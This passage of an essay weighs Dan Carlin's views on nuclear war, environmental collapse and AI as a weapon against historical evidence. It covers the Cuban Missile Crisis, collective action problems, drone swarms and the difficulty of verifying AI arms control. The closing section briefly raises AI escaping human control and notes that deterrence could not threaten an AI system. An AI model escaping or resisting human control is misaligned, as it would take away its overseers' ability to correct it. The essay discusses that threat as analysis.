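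The chance of avoiding nuclear war depends on the number of years considered. The figures below illustrate this and come from neither Russell nor Carlin. They use the earlier arithmetic of small yearly risks, on the same assumptions, to give the chance of avoiding nuclear war for a whole period. The middle column covers the 81 years from 1945 to 2026.

| Yearly risk | 50 years | 81 years | 200 years |
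|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 61% | 44% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 92% | 82% |

At a 1 percent yearly risk of falling, a tightrope walker would probably last 50 years but probably not 200. Russell's version, which uses 200 years, is therefore much stronger than the 50-year version Carlin gave Fridman. The world had already lasted 25 years longer than that when they spoke.

The table also helps with Fridman's question. Eighty-one years without a nuclear war would be very surprising if the risk were 5 percent a year, so it is good evidence against a risk that high. But it would be unsurprising at either 1 percent or 0.1 percent, and those two rates give very different chances of a nuclear war over two centuries.

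In Russell's tightrope image, the danger also stays constant, whereas treaties and hotlines can change the risk of nuclear war. If the yearly risk started at 1 percent and halved every decade, the chance of never having a nuclear war would be about 82 percent. The actual risk surely hasn't fallen that smoothly.

### Kennedy in 1962

Fridman next asked Carlin to bet on how human civilization would destroy itself or collapse. Fridman listed nuclear weapons, social breakdown through more traditional wars, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, and something nobody expects yet. The discussion lasted about twelve minutes, according to the timestamps on the Lex Fridman Podcast page. Carlin did not discuss AI. He said his view depended on how well people can focus collectively, and he started with a case in which they hadn't needed to.

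That case was the Cuban Missile Crisis. Carlin said he had never been a Kennedy worshiper, but that Kennedy "by himself probably made decisions that saved a hundred million or more lives", because everyone around him favored a course that led to war. The number is reasonable if the fighting would have spread. Skeptic cites a 1957 US Strategic Air Command estimate of 360 to 525 million casualties in the first week of a nuclear exchange with the Soviet bloc. Carlin's claim that Kennedy acted by himself, against everyone around him, needs more correction.

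Kennedy secretly taped his meetings with his advisers, so we know much of what they said. On the first day, 16 October, he expected to bomb the missile sites. McNamara raised the idea of a blockade that day. The military chiefs wanted air strikes and an invasion, and General Curtis LeMay told Kennedy that a blockade was almost as bad as appeasing Hitler at Munich. But by 20 October most of the civilian advisers had come to support a blockade, and Kennedy chose it.

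Carlin's description fits 27 October better. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was now demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Most of Kennedy's advisers opposed a trade, but he kept saying that the world would find it reasonable. That evening he sent his brother Robert to secretly promise the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would be removed. Even then he had help, since Secretary of State Dean Rusk had suggested keeping the promise secret.

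The outcome also depended on Khrushchev. He had caused the crisis by sending missiles to Cuba, but he kept his ships from challenging the blockade, and he was alarmed when Fidel Castro called for a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded. On 28 October he announced that he would remove the missiles. If he had refused, Kennedy might not have held back for another week.

Neither leader had full control. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane on 27 October without Moscow's permission. Stanford University Press' *Table of Contents for My Journey at the Nuclear Brink*, which summarizes a memoir by William Perry, who later became defense secretary, credits luck as much as crisis management for the peaceful outcome. It adds that some local commanders had discretion to start fighting and nearly did. Kennedy's judgment was probably necessary for that outcome but far from sufficient.

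Carlin drew a general lesson from the case, telling Fridman that he trusts people as individuals but that in groups they behave like a herd and sink to the lowest common denominator. In 1962 one person's ethics could decide the matter, but one person's ethics could also lead to nuclear war. Jim Walsh, in an MIT OpenCourseWare interview, says that the planet dies in 30 minutes only if "some man who has control of thousands of nuclear weapons" decides on it. Radiolab (2017) tells of Harold Hering, an Air Force officer who trained to launch nuclear missiles. He learned that two officers had to confirm an order with each other, so that neither could launch alone. He asked what similar check there was on the president who gave the order, and the Air Force discharged him.

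### The odds-on favorite

Carlin bet on environmental damage. He considers climate change too narrow a way to talk about it, and told Fridman to look at the trash. He said that stopping the damage would take sacrifices from perhaps 85 percent of people around the world, and that we don't have 600 years to figure it out. In his view, Americans won't make those sacrifices if China doesn't, and the international bodies that might organize the effort have lost their credibility.

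This is a *collective action problem*: everyone would gain if all made a sacrifice, but each has reason not to make it. Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Cutting pollution costs a country 10 and produces benefits worth 50, spread evenly over all 100. A country that cuts alone pays 10 and gets back 0.5. If all of them cut, each pays 10 and gets back 50, for a net gain of 40. Yet whatever the others do, each country is better off by 9.5 if it doesn't cut.

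Fridman hoped that a charismatic leader would step up and inspire others, and that cooperation would spread, because he believed people have more love in them than hate. Carlin asked what would happen if the leader appeared in a country that didn't matter much, or blamed the Jews for everything. He also thought Fridman had divided the world too neatly into love and evil, when self-interest was more likely to decide the outcome. A coal miner, for example, has a hard time separating the good of the planet from the need to feed a family. Carlin's explanation is better here, because everyone in the 100-country example can be decent and still not make the cuts.

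He added that the threat is slow, while evolution prepared people for immediate danger. He has quite a lot of faith in humanity when disaster is imminent. A leader considering an attack on China understands at once that 50 million people could be dead tomorrow, but a warning that the planet will die in three generations doesn't have the same force.

Carlin picked the environment because it is the hardest threat to stop, but Fridman had asked what would end civilization. Serious environmental damage could be almost certain without causing a collapse, and a nuclear war could be much more destructive even if it is unlikely. Ranking the two threats requires knowing how likely each is to happen and how likely it would then be to cause a collapse. Carlin didn't discuss the second probability.

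The contrast with nuclear weapons is also less sharp than Carlin made it. One leader can end a crisis, but eliminating the weapons is another collective action problem, because no nuclear power wants to disarm alone. That problem involves nine governments, though, rather than 85 percent of humanity.

Carlin saw a way around the problem. He had toured SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, but Tesla, Musk's electric car company, impressed him more. Musk tried to build a car that selfish buyers would want, rather than asking people to drive a bad one for the sake of the environment. Even people who don't believe there is an environmental problem would then help to solve it. In the terms of the example, Tesla tries to turn the cost of 10 into a gain, so nobody has to wait for anyone else to act.

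The history of the ozone layer supports Carlin. Chemicals called CFCs were destroying it slowly and invisibly, which is the sort of threat he expects people to ignore. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit CFCs, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined the agreement. A few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes, so hardly anyone had to give anything up.

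But governments had to push the companies, and they helped Tesla too. It received a $465 million federal loan in 2010, its American buyers got tax credits, and it earned large sums by selling emissions credits to other carmakers. The self-interest that Carlin admired therefore depended partly on voters and officials who had already agreed to pay for public support.

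## What Carlin has said about AI

Carlin has said very little about AI. His clearest remarks are a few sentences about drones in a 2024 interview. A 2026 conversation went further, but it is uncertain how much of that was his own view.

### Before 2024

Carlin didn't discuss AI in 2020 when Fridman listed it among the things that might end civilization. During the pandemic, he brought back *Common Sense* after a gap of years with an episode about the cycle of revenge between America's parties. According to the summary in Metacast's *A Recipe for Caesar*, he set that conflict within an accelerating "Information Revolution". The summary doesn't mention AI.

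Carlin had an obvious opportunity to discuss AI in December 2021, when he interviewed Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and had warned about AI for years. But Hardcore History: Addendum (2021), the show Carlin uses for interviews and shorter pieces, describes the episode as a discussion of science and engineering in war. In his own announcement, which appears in Tesla North's *Listen to Elon Musk on Dan Carlin’s Hardcore History Podcast* (2021), Carlin promised "military tech, war planes and other such historical subjects".

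A host brought up AI when Carlin appeared on Last Podcast on the Left in 2023. Henry Zebrowski wondered whether people would one day talk about the internet as they now talk about nuclear weapons, and Ben Kissel added "AI, things of that nature". Carlin answered about the digital world in general. He had just said that people born since the invention of nuclear weapons have had a gun to their heads all their lives and may no longer notice it. He then made a similar point about his oldest daughter, who was born around the year of the first iPhone and can't imagine life before texting.

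Carlin's point was that people stop noticing whatever they grew up with, so it would be wrong to quote this as him comparing AI with nuclear weapons. His point may well apply to AI, since a child born in 2023 won't remember a world without chatbots, but that is an extension of what he said.

In the same interview he again asked whether people can live with their own weapons, assuming those weapons would keep getting more powerful. The question could apply to AI, although he didn't name it.

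### Drone swarms and the aircraft carrier

Carlin brought up AI himself in March 2024, when Gillespie asked him whether the world might return to the one their parents grew up in, with grinding poverty and war taken for granted. Carlin replied that warfare was going through a real change, noting that drones had sunk ships in the war between Russia and Ukraine. He mentioned an article in that day's Wall Street Journal about using future AI capabilities to let swarms of drones work together. He said that if a $13 billion aircraft carrier became "a vulnerable piece of floating hardware", and American power depended on carriers, everything could go "topsy-turvy".

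The military reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A carrier and its escorts have a limited supply of ammunition. Suppose, for illustration, that they can stop 200 drones before they run out, and that an attacker sends 300 at $50,000 each. A hundred drones get through, and the whole attack costs $15 million. AI matters because human pilots would struggle to coordinate 300 drones, and because a drone that finds its own target can still attack if jamming cuts its radio link to a pilot.

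But the naval drones that sank Russian ships had human operators, and the ships were much smaller than a carrier. In December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* at sea, and carriers soon replaced battleships as the most important warships. The United States had many battleships, yet it came out stronger because it could build more carriers than anyone else. So the effect of drone swarms on American power will depend partly on who builds the best ones. And the loss of American dominance would change the balance of power, which is far less severe than civilizational collapse.

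### The Big Think interview

In 2025 Carlin told CU Boulder that people are now part of a "mass giant human experiment", but his examples were smartphones and Facebook, not AI. That September he appeared on the podcast of Sam Harris, who has warned for years about losing control of AI. *How Did We Get Here?* (Harris, 2025) lists many topics from their conversation, including executive orders, immigration and Holocaust denial, but AI isn't among them.

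By July 2026 Carlin had recorded a much more relevant interview with Kmele Foster, Big Think's *Dan Carlin on the myth of a shared reality*. Its last segment, which starts after an hour and eleven minutes, is titled "Stop calling AI a product when it's a weapon".

That title isn't safe to quote as Carlin's words. Another segment is called "Today's chaos was seeded 50 years ago", but in it Carlin said that people would probably trace the roots of the present back "30, 40, 50 years". The editors evidently made that remark more definite, and they may have done the same with his remark about AI.

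The app Recall produced a machine-written summary of the video, dated 10 July 2026, which gives the substance of the segment. It doesn't say which man made which point. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A government can put restrictions on a consumer product.
2. AI is also a military product, and countries at risk from an enemy go into a kind of survival mode.
3. If China is developing military AI too, its rivals will treat that as a threat to their existence.
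4. AI development may therefore blow past limits that would hold for a consumer product.

In this argument, AI is a weapon more because of who wants it and why than because of what it can do. Carlin is the more likely source of the argument, since he was the guest and the editors chose the idea as a title, but that is an inference. The summary also includes a comparison with nuclear technology, which has military and civilian uses, and a worry about "autonomous murder machines". It includes no proposals for addressing any of this.

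Parts of the conversation were more hopeful. The two men discussed using AI to summarize opposing views and to test one's own opinions, and the possibility that cheaper models would stop any one company from dominating with a biased product. They also discussed the danger of a police state built with AI.

Elsewhere in the interview, Carlin was cautious about historical comparison. He called the internet "the big X" and a "wild card" because it hadn't existed before. Without it, he said, he would be comparing the present to similar circumstances in the past. He wondered what happens to children who attach themselves to a computer at 10 or 11, and how that affects society. If the internet makes historical analogy unreliable, AI presumably makes it more so. Carlin didn't draw that conclusion, but it is a reason to be careful with the nuclear comparison too.

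### Weapon or product

The case for treating AI as a weapon is much stronger now than it was in 2024. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes the war in Iran as America's first full-scale AI war. It says that fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack, are already being tested. *The Human Cost of AI in War* (Moffett, 2026) argues that precision isn't enough to limit civilian casualties, and that AI targeting hides much of the harm. American air planners had also put their hopes in precision bombing before they firebombed Tokyo.

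There is also evidence that rules for consumers don't apply to armies. The European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious AI law of its time, exempts systems used only for military purposes. In *Beyond Belief*, an essay for the US Army War College, Hill and Gerras (2024) write that moral objections have a "dismal record" of limiting terrible weapons. They think people do better at governing the use of a weapon after it has spread, and conclude that ethical concerns shouldn't hold back military AI that makes lethal decisions on its own.

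Their history is a little too bleak, because in 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons before armies had put them into general use. But armies could do without blinding lasers fairly easily, and they may find it harder to give up a drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio.

Recall's summary gives hallucinations, false statements that AI models present as fact, as a key reason fully autonomous systems aren't yet possible. I doubt that unreliability will hold armies back for long, because when British bombers couldn't hit factories, the air force had them bomb cities instead.

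Hallucinations can also be dangerous when people still make the decisions. In September 2026 CNN's Katie Bo Lillis reported that an AI-assisted intelligence report had sent the US military after a Chinese ship supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The report was a hallucination, and it "almost started a war". *The Real Danger Of AI Is That It Is Run By Evil Warmongers* (Johnstone, 2026) quotes Lillis's post and adds that planes were apparently already in the air when human intelligence caught the mistake. The danger was similar to the one aboard the submarine B-59.

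The obvious objection to treating all AI as a weapon is that it is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, was built to calculate artillery tables, but nobody now considers laptops weapons for that reason. More than a billion people use AI, mostly for ordinary work and study, and treating it all as a weapon would impose secrecy and licensing on the tools they use.

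The companies' business shows how hard it is to separate the two uses. According to WBUR (2026), the Pentagon gave contracts of roughly $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic, whose business plan is to sell to corporations, was the first that officials cleared for classified use. A guest on the program said the government then tried to punish Anthropic for not letting the military use its AI however it wanted.

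AI is therefore both a weapon and a product, so the title is wrong if taken literally. But the segment's argument only requires military competition to be strong enough to break the limits that civilians would like, and the Anthropic dispute is some evidence that it is.

International talks are a better test of the argument. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014. The meetings decide by consensus, so a single country can block a rule. The talks had still produced no binding rules in August 2023, when the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The Pentagon cited competition with China as the reason.

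In November 2024 Presidents Biden of the United States and Xi of China agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their understanding didn't cover conventional weapons such as drones.

All this looks like the gap Carlin describes between the weapons and institutions of the 1940s. The gap may not be permanent, since governments did agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, though it took them 23 years after Hiroshima.

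### How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

The nuclear comparison fits the rivalry between governments much better than it fits AI itself. Each government fears that the other will get ahead, and neither wants to stop alone.

In 1945 the US government owned the bomb, the factories and the material, so President Truman didn't have to negotiate with a supplier over how he could use the weapon. Only a few governments have nuclear weapons even today, whereas private companies develop the leading AI models and anyone can download some of the others. More people would have to agree to any limits on AI, though a handful of companies still own the best models.

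Nuclear weapons are also easier to monitor than AI. Inspectors can count missiles, and instruments around the world can detect a test explosion. Inspectors can also tell civilian nuclear fuel from weapons material fairly easily, because most power reactors run on uranium with about 3 to 5 percent of the isotope uranium-235, while a weapon usually needs about 90 percent. AI has no such gap between civilian and military use, because the same model can summarize a contract or an intelligence report.

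An autonomous drone may look exactly like one that needs a pilot, and a software update could make a piloted drone autonomous overnight. An inspector who counted every drone in a hangar still wouldn't know how many could attack without a human decision. The data centers that train the leading models would be easier to inspect because they are enormous and use a great deal of electricity and specialized chips.

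AI models are also much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Other countries needed years to catch up with the American bomb, partly because they had to produce their own uranium or plutonium. An AI model is a file, so someone who steals it or downloads it legally can run it on suitable computers without repeating the work that produced it. This also weakens deterrence, which depends on knowing whom to retaliate against. If many groups have the same model, it may be hard to tell who used it.

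Finally, an AI system, unlike a bomb, can choose a target and make a plan. The AI researcher Nate Soares worries about this more than about weapons. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and at an American Museum of Natural History debate he defined the "it" as superintelligence, or AI better than the best humans at every mental task. He contrasted his concern with the popular fear that people will hand guns to AI. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, he argued that more powerful AI has put humanity on a path to extinction unless countries quickly agree to a binding freeze on most advanced AI research. This existential risk wouldn't require anyone to build AI into a weapon.

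None of Carlin's known remarks deals with AI escaping human control. The book by Soares and Yudkowsky came up in the Big Think conversation, but Recall's summary doesn't identify who mentioned it or include any discussion of that danger. The "autonomous murder machines" are a different worry, since a weapon that kills its intended targets is doing what its owners built it to do.

Carlin usually asks whether people can handle the power of their weapons, which assumes that people are using them. If AI systems used them instead, the nuclear precedent would offer little help, because deterrence works by threatening leaders who have cities and lives to lose. It isn't clear what a government could threaten an AI system with.
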